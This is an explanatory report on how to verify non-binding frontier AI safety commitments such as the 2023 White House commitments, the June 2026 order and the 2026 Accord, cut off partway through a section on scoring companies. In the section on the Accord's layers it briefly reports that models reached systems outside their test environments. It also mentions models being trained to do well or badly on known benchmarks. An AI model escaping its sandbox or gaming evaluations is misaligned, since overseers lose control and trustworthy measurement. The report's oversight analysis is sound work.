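# Verifying non-binding AI safety commitments before binding rules apply

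## What a non-binding commitment is and what verifying it requires

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, have promised governments that, for safety, they will test models before releasing them, let outsiders examine their safeguards, protect the files that contain the models and publish what they learn. No court enforces these promises. Many of the people who negotiated them expected law to take over, but Congress has yet to pass a law on frontier models in the United States, where most of these companies are based. In the meantime, governments, customers and the public need a way to tell whether a company has kept its promises, and a way to settle disputes about this between the company and its critics.

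### Commitments and the ways of checking them

Take a simple promise. A developer tells a government agency that the agency will get the developer's next model before the public does.

A commitment is a statement by an identifiable party of what it will do. Official documents often mix commitments with statements of belief. President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Accord) on 29 September 2026. In the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the signatories first declare a belief that every company is responsible for developing its technology safely. They then commit to four layers of controls and audits, which, unlike a belief, they can keep or break.

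A commitment is non-binding if the document that contains it sets no legal penalty for breaking it. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but the National Law Review pointed out that it contains no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance. The government's obligations to developers can also be unenforceable. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order Trump signed in June, invites developers to give the government early access to certain models. Under its closing clause, the order creates no right enforceable in court against the United States, so a developer cannot sue under the order if an agency handles its model carelessly.

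The definition concerns only the document. Other laws may still apply to the same conduct, for instance if a company misleads its investors about testing. Some statutes are vague, and a non-binding commitment can be specific. For example, a developer could promise, with no legal force, to hand over a named model on a named day, and anyone with the receipt could check that it did.

A commitment is interim if the parties mean it to last until binding rules replace it. Seven companies made such promises at the White House in July 2023, intending them to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force", according to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio took a similar view of the promises companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Tech Monitor quoted him as saying that other regulatory measures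 would "obviously" have to accompany them. The signatories of the Accord wrote only that codifying its steps "may make sense" over time.

Once the developer has promised to give the agency its model, people can do four different things about that promise. Officials and companies often use the words for these things interchangeably.

- Monitoring is collecting information about what the developer does. The agency logs the day its access began, which version of the model it received and the day the public got it.
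- Evaluation is a test of what the model can do or how well its safeguards hold. The agency's staff might ask the model to find flaws in software and count its successes.
- An audit is an outside examination of whether the company's controls exist and work as stated. The auditor would look for a step in the release procedure that holds back a launch until the agency has had the model, and would ask whether staff have ever skipped it.
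- Verification is judging, from whatever information the other activities have produced, whether the developer kept this particular promise.

A good evaluation, a favorable audit or a complete log may not show whether a developer kept its promise. An agency might evaluate a model very well, but if the model arrived two days after the public release, the developer still broke its promise to provide it beforehand. An auditor might find the release procedure sound in general, even though staff bypassed it once, for the model in question. Or the agency might have a complete log and still be unable to reach a verdict, because nobody specified whether an early, unfinished version of the model counts.

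The Accord's signatories undertake to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" who will assess whether controls "are operating as intended". That assessment is an audit, even if the person doing it is called an evaluator. A company that paid outsiders only to test its model's abilities would not have met this commitment.

### Six things a promise must state

Verification compares conduct with a promise, so the promise needs enough content to make the comparison possible. It must include six items, which the table shows for the example.

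| The promise must state | A checkable version of the example |
| --- | --- |
| Who acts | The developer, named as a company, with its subsidiaries |
| What they do | Give the agency's testers working access to the model, with and without its safeguards |
| Which models | Every model that the agency has designated in writing |
| By when | At least 30 days before anyone outside the company gets the model |
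| What evidence they produce | A dated record of access that identifies the exact version |
| Who receives it | The agency at once, and the public in summary on the day of release |

Real promises seldom look like this. At the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, developers made a version of the same promise, but accounts differ on how many did. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* counted four developers that had agreed to open their systems to testing before deployment, while Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* counted eight that had agreed to "deepen" access. If only four did, the other companies had promised nothing. It is clearer who signed the Accord. Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos attended the White House meeting without signing, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only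 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, so Microsoft and Amazon have promised nothing under it.

The promised act can be just as hard to define. A promise to "deepen" access sets no threshold, so a company that had given almost none could keep it by giving slightly more. The 2023 commitments include a promise to reward outsiders for reporting weaknesses, either through bounties, contests or prizes or by adding AI systems to an existing bug bounty programme. The wording leaves room for disagreement about what complies. A year later, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* counted it as a failure that OpenAI's programme excluded problems with its models. But the same article quoted Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who had assessed the companies, as saying that even a bounty with many such exclusions "arguably complies". Business Standard's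 *US AI accord* noted that the Accord sets no common auditor and no single testing method. The same problem may therefore arise on a larger scale, with six companies each doing something different and all claiming to have done what they promised.

Where the 2023 commitments mention particular models, they apply only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4, Claude 2 and three others as markers. The clause does not say whether "current" refers to July 2023 or to a frontier that moves. If the frontier is fixed at July 2023, the promises cover many later models, but if it moves, they do not cover a new model that is slightly weaker than a rival's. Under the June 2026 order, a model becomes a "covered frontier model" when the director of the National Security Agency determines that its cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. A developer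 may learn that its model is covered while outsiders cannot tell whether it is.

"Before release" doesn't specify a single date, because companies release models in stages, first to their own staff, then to chosen partners, then to the public. Under the June 2026 order, access comes before the release to "other trusted partners" and lasts "up to" 30 days, so on a literal reading a single day would be enough.

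Who can check a commitment depends on the remaining items, the evidence and its recipient. Checking is easiest when the promised act is itself a publication. In 2023, the companies promised a public report on every significant new model within scope, covering among other things their safety evaluations and the results of adversarial testing. Of the eight commitments made that year, this one comes closest to passing the whole test, because anyone can look for the report and read it. However, "significant" is undefined, and companies may withhold results on dangerous capabilities if they think disclosing them would be irresponsible. The promise to "prioritize research on societal risks" is at the other extreme. It specifies no amount, date or form of proof, and it is hard to think of conduct that would clearly break it.

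Verification depends on who receives the evidence as well as on whether it exists. Under the Accord, a company's directors could verify a promise that the public cannot, because auditors report to a committee of the board and, as the National Law Review observed, nothing in the document requires anyone to publish the reports.

There is a reasonable case for describing the content of the tests loosely. It is a weak reason to leave out the name of the company, the deadline, the record and the recipient, which can all be specified before the science is settled. The 2023 document describes safety evaluation as "an open area of scientific inquiry", and a detailed test written that summer might have been useless a year later. Several people told Transformer that voluntary commitments had the advantage of speed and flexibility, and let policymakers see prototypes of possible rules in action. The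 National Law Review similarly argues that a regulation requiring effective controls may stay useful longer than a detailed technical prescription.

### Four possible verdicts

Verification can lead to four verdicts. The developer has kept the promise if the evidence shows that the agency had every covered model in time, and has broken it if the evidence shows that a covered model came out before the agency had it. The promise is not yet due if the deadline has not arrived or the event that triggers the duty has not happened, as when the developer has no new model to release. In every other case, the verdict is that compliance cannot be determined.

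Showing that a developer broke a commitment is usually harder than showing that it kept one, because it requires evidence that something did not happen. A duty to produce records makes a breach easier to show. If the developer promised a dated record of access and no record exists on the due date, the missing record is itself a breach, and nobody has to reconstruct what happened inside the company.

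The Bletchley promise shows how easily people can mistake a promise that is not yet due, or one that outsiders cannot judge, for a broken one. Computer Weekly recounted a Politico report of late April 2024 that three of the four developers had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the access they had agreed to. A developer that had released no covered model since November 2023 had not broken its promise, because it was not yet due. If a developer had released a model, the verdict depends on whether the promise covered that model, and an outsider cannot tell without agreed terms on scope.

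If a commitment has no deadline, a company can delay meeting it indefinitely without breaking it. The passages of the Accord that The Western Journal quoted set no deadline for a company to have its outside auditor in place. A company with no auditor in December 2026 could say that it is still choosing one, and that claim would be hard to contradict.

A verdict of "cannot be determined" has two possible causes, with different remedies. The commitment may be worded too loosely, which only redrafting can fix, or the wording may be adequate but the evidence unavailable. Grant Fergusson of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, described the second case to Transformer, saying that companies said they had thoroughly red-teamed their models (had testers attack them in search of failures), but that outsiders knew neither the results nor what the testers had looked for.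 Both causes can also apply at once. After officials met the leading developers at the White House in August 2026, Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported on the government's decision not to publish its framework for frontier models. Outsiders therefore lack both the terms and the evidence they need to check whether a developer has followed that framework, though the government and the developer may have both.

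Companies have an interest in presenting "cannot be determined" as "kept", and critics in presenting it as "broken". Neither follows.

A finding of "kept" also means only that the company did what the commitment's wording required. According to a Washington Post report that Transformer summarised, OpenAI rushed its internal testing of GPT-4o through in a week, and a whistleblower said, "We basically failed at the process." The 2023 commitments include red-teaming but set no minimum time for it, so a rushed test can still satisfy the wording. Judging whether the test was any good requires examining the model or the company's procedures.

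### The main instruments

Six sets of documents contain most of the promises at issue. The White House announced the 2023 commitments in stages, with seven companies in *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), eight more that September in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), and Apple in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024). The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) originally listed sixteen organisations, and the government had added others by February 2025. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models by agreement with developers, made its most recent round of agreements in May 2026, EY reported. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign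 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the Accord's four layers.

| Date | Instrument | Parties | Subject |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 21 July 2023 | White House voluntary commitments | Seven companies, later sixteen | Eight promises, including red-teaming, security of model files and public reports |
| 21 May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul commitments) | Sixteen organisations at first, later more | Responsible development, and a published safety framework from each organisation |
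| 29 August 2024 | US testing agreements | CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, with Anthropic and OpenAI | Government testing before and after release |
| 5 May 2026 | New US testing agreements | CAISI and several leading developers | Government access before release |
| 2 June 2026 | June 2026 order | Federal agencies, and developers that choose to take part | Early government access to covered frontier models |
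| 29 September 2026 | The Accord | President Trump, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Internal controls, an internal checking team, outside audit and board oversight |

In the Seoul commitments, a safety framework is a developer's own published policy on which risks trigger which safeguards. Trump's June 2026 executive order told agencies to design a framework that developers might then join, so the order is not itself a commitment. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* gives 1 August 2026 as the deadline for that design.

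Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all agreed to the 2023 commitments, the Seoul commitments and the Accord. One release by any of them can therefore fall under several promises with different scopes and recipients. It may satisfy one promise while breaching another, which a single overall verdict on the company would not show.

### Where binding rules already apply

Binding rules take effect at different times in different places. The EU's AI Act has imposed legal duties on providers of general-purpose AI models since August 2025, including American developers that offer their models in Europe. In the United States, some states have acted before Congress. California's law on frontier developers took effect in January 2026, New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois will begin requiring audits in 2028.

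At the federal level, the commitments remain voluntary. In December, Keith wrote in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) that states were legislating "in the absence of comprehensive federal legislation". Many federal bills have been proposed, however. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) includes the FRONTIER Act, which would require developers to report incidents, undergo independent audits and keep assessing safety. It would also allow the Secretary of Commerce to suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

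Binding rules can also be weakened. In May 2026, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a law based on notice requirements. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), EPIC complained that the new version dropped "many important safety and testing requirements". The FRONTIER Act as introduced would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. One of its sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, proposed in November 2026 to let more protective state laws stand. Until Congress decides, a duty that binds a developer this year may become voluntary again.

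The overlap helps anyone checking a promise, because a report that a developer must file or publish under one jurisdiction's law can serve as evidence about a voluntary promise made in another, provided that the two cover the same model and the same act. But it also makes it harder to say when an interim promise ends. The 2023 commitments were to last until regulations on "substantially the same issues" arrived, but they did not specify which jurisdiction's regulations would count. A company could argue that European or Californian law has already released it from some of its promises. A critic could answer that the companies made those promises to the US government, so only a federal rule would replace them.

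## Comparing what was announced with what was written

Checking a commitment starts with its text. Officials, companies and news outlets usually describe an agreement before most people have read it, and these announced terms often differ from the written parameters, which are the thresholds, dates and duties the parties set down. Anyone can compare the two without access to a laboratory. The comparison shows whether a company made the promise that people attribute to it, and what actions or omissions would break that promise. The June 2026 order and the Accord are useful cases because people repeatedly described both in terms that the documents do not support.

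### The access window in the June 2026 order

Trump had planned to sign the order on 21 May 2026 but called off the ceremony hours beforehand. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) attributed the cancellation to an overnight pressure campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser. Politico obtained the draft and published it the next day, according to *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (PPC Land, 2026). Outsiders could therefore compare the draft with the order Trump signed in private on 2 June.

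The draft envisaged developers giving the government access to covered frontier models for "up to 90 days" before releasing them to "other trusted partners". The signed order cut the limit to 30 days. Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models* called this a compromise, since technology companies had pushed for 14. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, found only one other notable change, the addition of the Secretary of Commerce to the officials whom the agencies must consult.

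The second version cut the government's maximum testing time by two thirds. Neither version set a minimum, since both use the words "up to". Replacing "up to 90 days" with "at least 14 days" would have lowered the number further but required more of the developer, because it would have set a minimum.

News reports also described a different end to the window than the order does. In the order, the window ends before public release, when the developer plans to release the model to trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), a report from NPR, described government testing of models "up to 30 days before releasing them to the public". Engadget's *Trump signs scaled-back AI cybersecurity order* also counted the 30 days back from public release.

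Suppose a developer plans to give a model to several banks on 11 March and to the public on 1 June. Under the order, the government would get access before 11 March. If the 30 days were counted back from the public release, the developer could wait until 2 May, seven weeks after the banks got the model. The order is therefore stricter than the news reports suggested, and a critic who relied on those reports would miss a developer's failure to give the government access before its partners.

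Reports also differ from the order on who must do what. Hürriyet Daily News wrote that developers "will share" advanced models. In the order, Trump told agencies to design a framework through which developers "would be able to" provide access. The order requires officials to create this option, but developers have no obligation until they choose to use it.

The White House's fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), also differs from the order. It leaves out the 30 days and describes a classified benchmark "against which industry may assess their models". Under the published order, government agencies build the benchmark and use it to assess models, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models pass the threshold. A developer that had read only the fact sheet might think it could decide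 for itself whether its model was covered.

This sort of comparison stops at the classified benchmark and threshold, since agencies share their assessments only with developers and researchers, "as appropriate".

### A framework that outsiders cannot read

The framework was due on 1 August. On 3 August a White House official told reporters that it "was complete by the deadline", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. The White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Because the framework was not public, only the officials and the companies they had consulted could check whether the deadline had been met.

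Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework. On 4 August, White House staff went through the finished version with a larger group of companies, and Nolan reported that those present agreed to it.

Some details came from unnamed people briefed by officials or companies. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*, the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The sources added that there was no clear definition of "state-of-the-art" or of a national security risk. During the review, models would be kept in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who used them and limits on employees' access. Officials from various parts of the administration would carry out the review, with no single office in charge. Officials also encouraged companies to hand over versions as close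 as possible to those they planned to release.

If these accounts are accurate, the framework and the order define the same term differently. The order uses a classified threshold for cyber capability and makes no distinction between closed models and open ones, whose developers publish the files so that anyone can run them. An open model could therefore pass the order's threshold and still fall outside the framework. Axios' sources may have simplified the definition, and outsiders can't check without the text.

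The limit on employees' access is just as hard to interpret. Nolan took it to mean that a developer's own staff might lose some access to its model while the government examined it. That would be a heavier burden than anything in the published order, and it would affect how companies use unreleased models internally. But "employees" could also mean government employees, in which case the limit would be an ordinary security precaution.

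The access logs are the most promising detail for verification. A log that recorded the version, its users and the dates would settle most disputes about whether the government had a model in time, but only for people allowed to see the log. Even they would face a practical difficulty, because there is no single reviewing office. A developer could deliver a model to one office while another reported, in good faith, that it had received nothing.

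Officials have given little explanation for withholding the framework. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. The official who spoke to Axios acknowledged this difference but said that being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone", claiming discretion more than giving a reason. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* noted that the order does not require publication, so withholding the text does not breach it.

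A better argument for secrecy applies mainly to the benchmark. A developer that knew the test questions could train its model to do well or badly on them, and a foreign government could learn which capabilities worry American officials most. It is much harder to see what an adversary would gain from knowing how long a review lasts, which office receives the model or what confidentiality duties the reviewers have.

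Critics object to keeping the framework secret. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wrote that "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work," as Nolan reported. The group and the Center for Democracy and Technology led a coalition of more than 25 organisations from left and right that asked the White House to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) described the coalition's complaint that secrecy entrenches the biggest laboratories. Officials had previewed the framework with selected companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers, who cannot prepare for a review whose terms they have not seen.

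Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime", although the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. Before the signing, Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Engadget that an opaque procedure would let an administration block a model for political reasons and cite security as the pretext. The published order is not enough to determine whether they are right, because this kind of pressure would come from the framework's conditions and how officials apply them.

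As of 10 September, the White House had not published the framework or indicated when it might, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It does not appear to have published it since. CBS News added that neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review, or even disclose that one took place.

The public's knowledge of any particular review therefore depends on what a participant volunteers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in early September that the company had submitted its Astra model, and called the process "productive". His statement is some evidence that a review happened, but it does not establish that OpenAI followed the framework. That would depend on when the government received the model, which version it received and whether any partner had it first. No one without the framework and the logs can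 determine whether OpenAI complied.

### The Accord's four layers

Trump posted the Accord publicly on Truth Social with a page of signatures, Mascellino reported. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* gives its other title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The text is one page long and contains few terms precise enough to compare with what a company does.

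Each company first commits to implementing "robust internal controls" to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether a model acts as its developers intend). The controls apply during training and deployment, in areas "like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats". They are also meant to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Mascellino linked that wording to disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had reached systems outside their test environments.

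The hacking clause comes closest to promising a result. If a signatory's model broke into another company's network, a critic would say the signatory had broken its commitment. The signatory could answer that it had the controls it promised, and that even robust controls sometimes fail. Both positions are arguable because the Accord sets no measure of "robust".

The next layer is a team inside the company, which the company will "empower" to make sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems. The passages that The Western Journal quoted do not specify the team's size or whether it can stop a launch. A company that already had a safety team could claim to have kept this promise on the day it signed.

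An outside auditor or evaluator then assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". The company decides how they are intended to operate. Suppose a company intends to check only one in every thousand actions that its model takes on the internet, and does so. An auditor could confirm this and report that the control operates as intended. The Accord contains no test standard for judging whether one in a thousand is enough.

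Finally, an independent committee of the board of directors oversees the arrangement, receives reports from the internal and external checkers, and ensures that the company fixes the problems they find. The quoted text leaves open whether "independent" excludes only executives or also large investors and business partners.

The Accord also has no dates, penalty, supervising agency or named auditor. But the signatories agreed to meet and "establish standards and best practices", which could fill one gap.

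Descriptions of the Accord were often firmer than its wording. Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that the leaders of "every major American lab" had committed to it, although Microsoft and Amazon had not. Yeni Şafak reported that internal teams must ensure problems are "addressed immediately", but the clause on internal teams requires only that "any issues are remediated". The word "promptly" appears in the opening statement of what the signatories believe, not in that clause. A critic who accused a company of breaking the Accord by taking three months to fix a problem would therefore be relying on Yeni Şafak's wording.

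### The December deadlines

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). In mid-October Gold reported that the group had adopted its charter (*White House's AI task force gets to work*, 2026). On 3 December the group's members met representatives of the companies that had signed the Accord, and the White House issued a statement with the Accord's first dates.

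CNA (2026) quoted much of that statement. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, quoted the clause on technical controls most fully in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), and its quotation is consistent with CNA's shorter version.

| Subject | The Accord, 29 September 2026 | White House statement, 3 December 2026 | Date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internal team | "Empower" a team to ensure that controls work and problems get fixed | Companies "agreed" to form a team | 31 December 2026 |
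| Outside auditor | Work with an independent auditor or evaluator who assesses whether controls operate as intended | Companies "agreed" to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" | 31 December 2026 |
| Technical controls | Implement them | Companies "agreed" to announce "a roadmap and timeline" for implementing them | 31 December 2026 |
| Standards | Meet to establish standards and best practices | Companies "committed" to having "minimum internal standards" in place | 31 January 2027 |
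| Board committee | Designate an independent committee to oversee the controls and receive reports | Each company "will aim" to have the committee meet and review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's judgment that the meeting "adds heft" to the agreement. Semafor is right as far as the auditor is concerned. Before December, a company without an auditor could have taken as long as it liked to choose one. If it has none on 1 January 2027, it has failed to do what the White House announced.

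The verbs determine what a critic could prove from a missed date. "Agreed" and "committed" are equally strong here, since each goes with an action and a date, and neither carries a penalty. "Will aim" is weaker. If a company's board committee has not met by 31 January, a critic also has to show that the company did not really try, and the company can point to a meeting that it scheduled and then postponed. The White House used "will aim" for the only body in the statement whose task is to review compliance with the Accord.

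News outlets misreported these differences in both directions. The News International's *Trump administration's latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) reported that companies "must" do several of these things, including hold the committee meeting, so someone who relied on it would call a late meeting a breach. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026), on the small news site Paktechstan, applied "will aim" to all the measures, which would lead a reader to excuse a company that had hired no auditor.

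The statement is also weaker evidence than the Accord of what the companies promised, because executives signed the Accord, while the December terms come from the White House's account of what the companies had agreed. A company that disliked a deadline could say that the White House had overstated it. A signed copy or a matching announcement from the company would prevent that argument. A smaller problem is that CNA listed SpaceX where the Accord lists xAI, another of Musk's companies, so it is unclear which company's board is supposed to form the committee.

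#### Controls, plans and standards

In September the companies promised to implement controls, and in December they agreed to announce a roadmap for implementing them. Starting with a roadmap may be sensible, since complicated monitoring systems take time to build. The December commitment is also easy to check, because by 1 January each company will either have announced a roadmap or not. But the statement does not limit what the roadmap may contain, so a company could meet the December deadline by announcing that its controls will be ready in 2029.

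The description of the controls also changed. The Accord covers capabilities and alignment, and it lists chemical threats. The controls in the December clause monitor alignment "around critical areas, including cybersecurity and biosecurity". The clause doesn't mention chemical threats, although "including" leaves room for them. The Accord refers to access in "unintended" ways and the statement to access in "unexpected" ways. If a developer has learned from its own tests that a model sometimes breaks out of its test environment, the next escape is still unintended but no longer unexpected. The official who drafted the statement probably treated the two words as synonyms, but a company defending itself after an incident might rely on the difference.

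The News International reported the reference to cybersecurity and biosecurity as a separate duty to draft roadmaps on those subjects. In the clause Sputnik quoted, the two subjects are examples of what the controls should monitor, so one roadmap covering the controls is enough to satisfy it.

The January promise on standards is also narrower than it sounds. Sputnik and CNA both quoted the words "minimum internal standards for internal controls", so each company could keep the promise by writing its own short document with its own minimum. Sputnik's headline refers to companies introducing "AI oversight standards", which suggests a common rulebook.

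The dates are also in an awkward order. Companies hire the auditor by the end of December, adopt standards for the controls a month later and install the controls on the dates in their roadmaps. At the start, the auditor may have no agreed standard to audit against and few new controls to examine. As Faisal pointed out, there is no deadline for completing an audit. When the board committees meet in January, they can check that the companies have hired people and announced plans, but probably not whether any of the new controls work.

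#### Whether the auditor's task changed

In the Accord, an outsider audits the company's controls. In December, the task became "to monitor model safety", which is different work and may call for different people. The December phrase also omits "independent" and the Accord's alternative of an "evaluator". A single Sputnik news item paraphrased the task in two more ways, as verifying the safety of models and as monitoring their security.

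The auditor's task probably did not change, since the meeting was held to implement the Accord and the board committees are to review compliance with it. The Accord is also signed and more carefully worded. Still, a company could hire a firm to run monthly tests on its model without ever showing that firm its internal procedures. This would fit what the White House described in December but break the promise the company signed in September. The White House could remove the doubt by confirming in one sentence that the auditor's task is the one in the Accord.

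### Rewriting the auditor clause

The auditor clause can be rewritten to pass the six-part test without becoming much longer. The table compares the present terms, including the December date, with one possible rewrite. The rewrite takes its scope threshold, 10^26 computing operations, from the FRONTIER Act, the bill before Congress.

| The promise must state | The clause now | A version that passes |
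| --- | --- | --- |
| Who acts | Each signatory | The signatory, and every subsidiary that trains or runs its models |
| What they do | Work with an auditor, who assesses whether controls operate "as intended" | Hire an outside auditor, give the auditor a written list of all safety controls and the purpose of each, and let the auditor test every control on the list |
| Which models | Frontier models, with no definition | Every model trained with more than 10^26 operations that the company released or used internally from January to March 2027 |
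| By when | Hire by 31 December 2026, with no date for the audit | Hire by 31 December 2026, with a signed audit report by 30 June 2027 |
| What evidence they produce | Reports, with no required contents | A dated contract, and a report that lists each control, how the auditor tested it and each failure |
| Who receives it | The board committee | The board committee and the task force receive the full report by 7 July 2027, and the public receives the auditor's name at hiring and a summary by 31 July 2027 |

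A company might hire its auditor on 20 December and run two covered models, one of them only for its own engineers. If the auditor examines only the public model, the company has broken the promise, and the internal model's absence from the report shows it. Under the present clause, the company could argue that the audit didn't have to cover a model it never released.

If the auditor examines both models and finds that a third of the controls do not work, the company has still kept its promise to undergo an audit and report the result. It may have broken its separate promise to have robust controls, and the board committee, the task force and the public would all have grounds for asking whether it did.

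The written list of controls deals with the problem of intention. A company that checks one action in a thousand would have to write that figure down before the audit began, and anyone who received the report could judge whether it was enough. The list does not make the company choose better controls. It also does not settle who is qualified and independent enough to be the auditor, which needs separate rules.

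The auditor can use whatever test methods are best in the spring of 2027, provided that the report describes them. The signatories would probably object more to the list of covered models and the public summary, since both could reveal unreleased products. A company could give the list to the task force in confidence and leave unreleased models out of the summary. The public would then know less, but the government could still verify the promise.

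### The arguments over vague wording

Vague wording helps parties reach agreement quickly. The length of the access window in the June order was disputed, with proposals ranging from 14 days to 90, and the final figure was well below the first one proposed. The Accord contained no figures to bargain over, and six competing companies signed it. It is impossible to know whether they would have refused a version with dates. They accepted dates nine weeks later, so the loose text may have been a useful first step, or the Accord could have included dates from the start.

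Companies can also work around precise terms. A developer could avoid the rewritten clause by training a model with slightly less than 10^26 operations, even if better methods had made that model more dangerous than larger ones. The term "frontier model" is harder to evade because its meaning changes as the technology advances.

Loose promises also sometimes produce useful disclosure. FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* noted that the 2023 White House commitments contained no explicit rules, yet Google and Salesforce published updates on their progress. It added that the companies might have done the work anyway. A company that reports without fixed terms also chooses which results to include.

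The same article shows a drawback of leaving terms open. After the 2024 election, FedScoop asked the sixteen signatories whether they would keep their commitments under a new president. Only some said explicitly that they would, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment, although a change of government was not among the events that would end the commitments. If the companies had also agreed to reconfirm their commitments every year, a company's silence would have been some evidence that it no longer stood by them.

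The main objection to vague wording is that it gives power over the outcome to whoever interprets it later. Under the Accord, the company mostly decides what "robust" and "as intended" mean. Under the unpublished framework, officials mostly decide what "state-of-the-art" means, if Axios' sources are right that it has no clear definition. This helps explain why people who disagree about regulation both disliked the June order. Senator Bernie Sanders said that it "does almost nothing to protect Americans", while Thierer complained of a "continuing fiction of 'voluntarism'", as Lennett reported. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, noted industry's fear that a voluntary system would later become mandatory. A precise text would help both sides by setting a minimum for what a company has to do and a limit on what officials may ask for.

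More precise wording can make a breach of a non-binding commitment visible to the people who might respond to it, including customers, investors and legislators, but it does not make the commitment enforceable. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, welcomed the June order but told Hürriyet Daily News that "Voluntary frameworks are not enough". He wanted the government to have the power to block dangerous releases, which no redrafting of a non-binding text would provide.

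Secrecy and vagueness are easier to justify for test methods than for procedure. The June order is public, but it provides for a classified benchmark and threshold. Officials could likewise publish the framework's procedure, review period and duties for each side, and keep the test questions in a classified annex.

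## Scoring companies on what they publish

Companies publish a good deal about their safety work in model reports, safety policies, blog posts and bug bounty rules. Anyone can compare these disclosures with the text of a promise, and several groups have scored companies this way. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen companies that signed the 2023 commitments. Other groups have graded safety practices more broadly or checked whether companies did what they promised at Seoul. All of these groups have to infer what a company does from what it chooses to disclose.

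### Turning eight commitments into 480 scores

The 2023 document is loosely worded, so Wang and colleagues divided its eight commitments into 30 indicators, each an excerpt from the document. They split the promise to report publicly on new models into seven indicators and the promise about bug bounties into two. Scoring sixteen companies on every indicator took 480 judgments.

Each judgment was a one or a zero. A one meant that the authors had found documents from the company showing that it had done what the excerpt describes. A zero meant that they had found no evidence or not enough, so a zero does not establish that the company broke its promise.

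The researchers scored only what the companies themselves had disclosed by 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analyses. They collected each company's main documents by hand. For every company and indicator, they then ran the same query through Perplexity, an AI search service, and read the documents it linked to.

Indicators that concern a particular model apply to the company's flagship model on that date. The commitments themselves differ in scope between signatories. The White House's July 2023 wording compares a new model with the industry's frontier, while its wording for the eight companies that joined in September compares it with the company's own most advanced model. A new model from a company well behind the frontier could therefore be in scope under the September wording but not under the July wording.

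Two of the authors scored all 480 pairs separately, giving a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and all four authors discussed each of the other 117 until they settled on a score. The authors call this "substantial agreement", but about half of the final scores are ones, so two people assigning ones at random at that rate would agree about half the time. The authors attribute many of the disagreements to ambiguous wording. They also refined their criteria as disagreements came up, which made the scores more consistent but meant settling some criteria after seeing the evidence.

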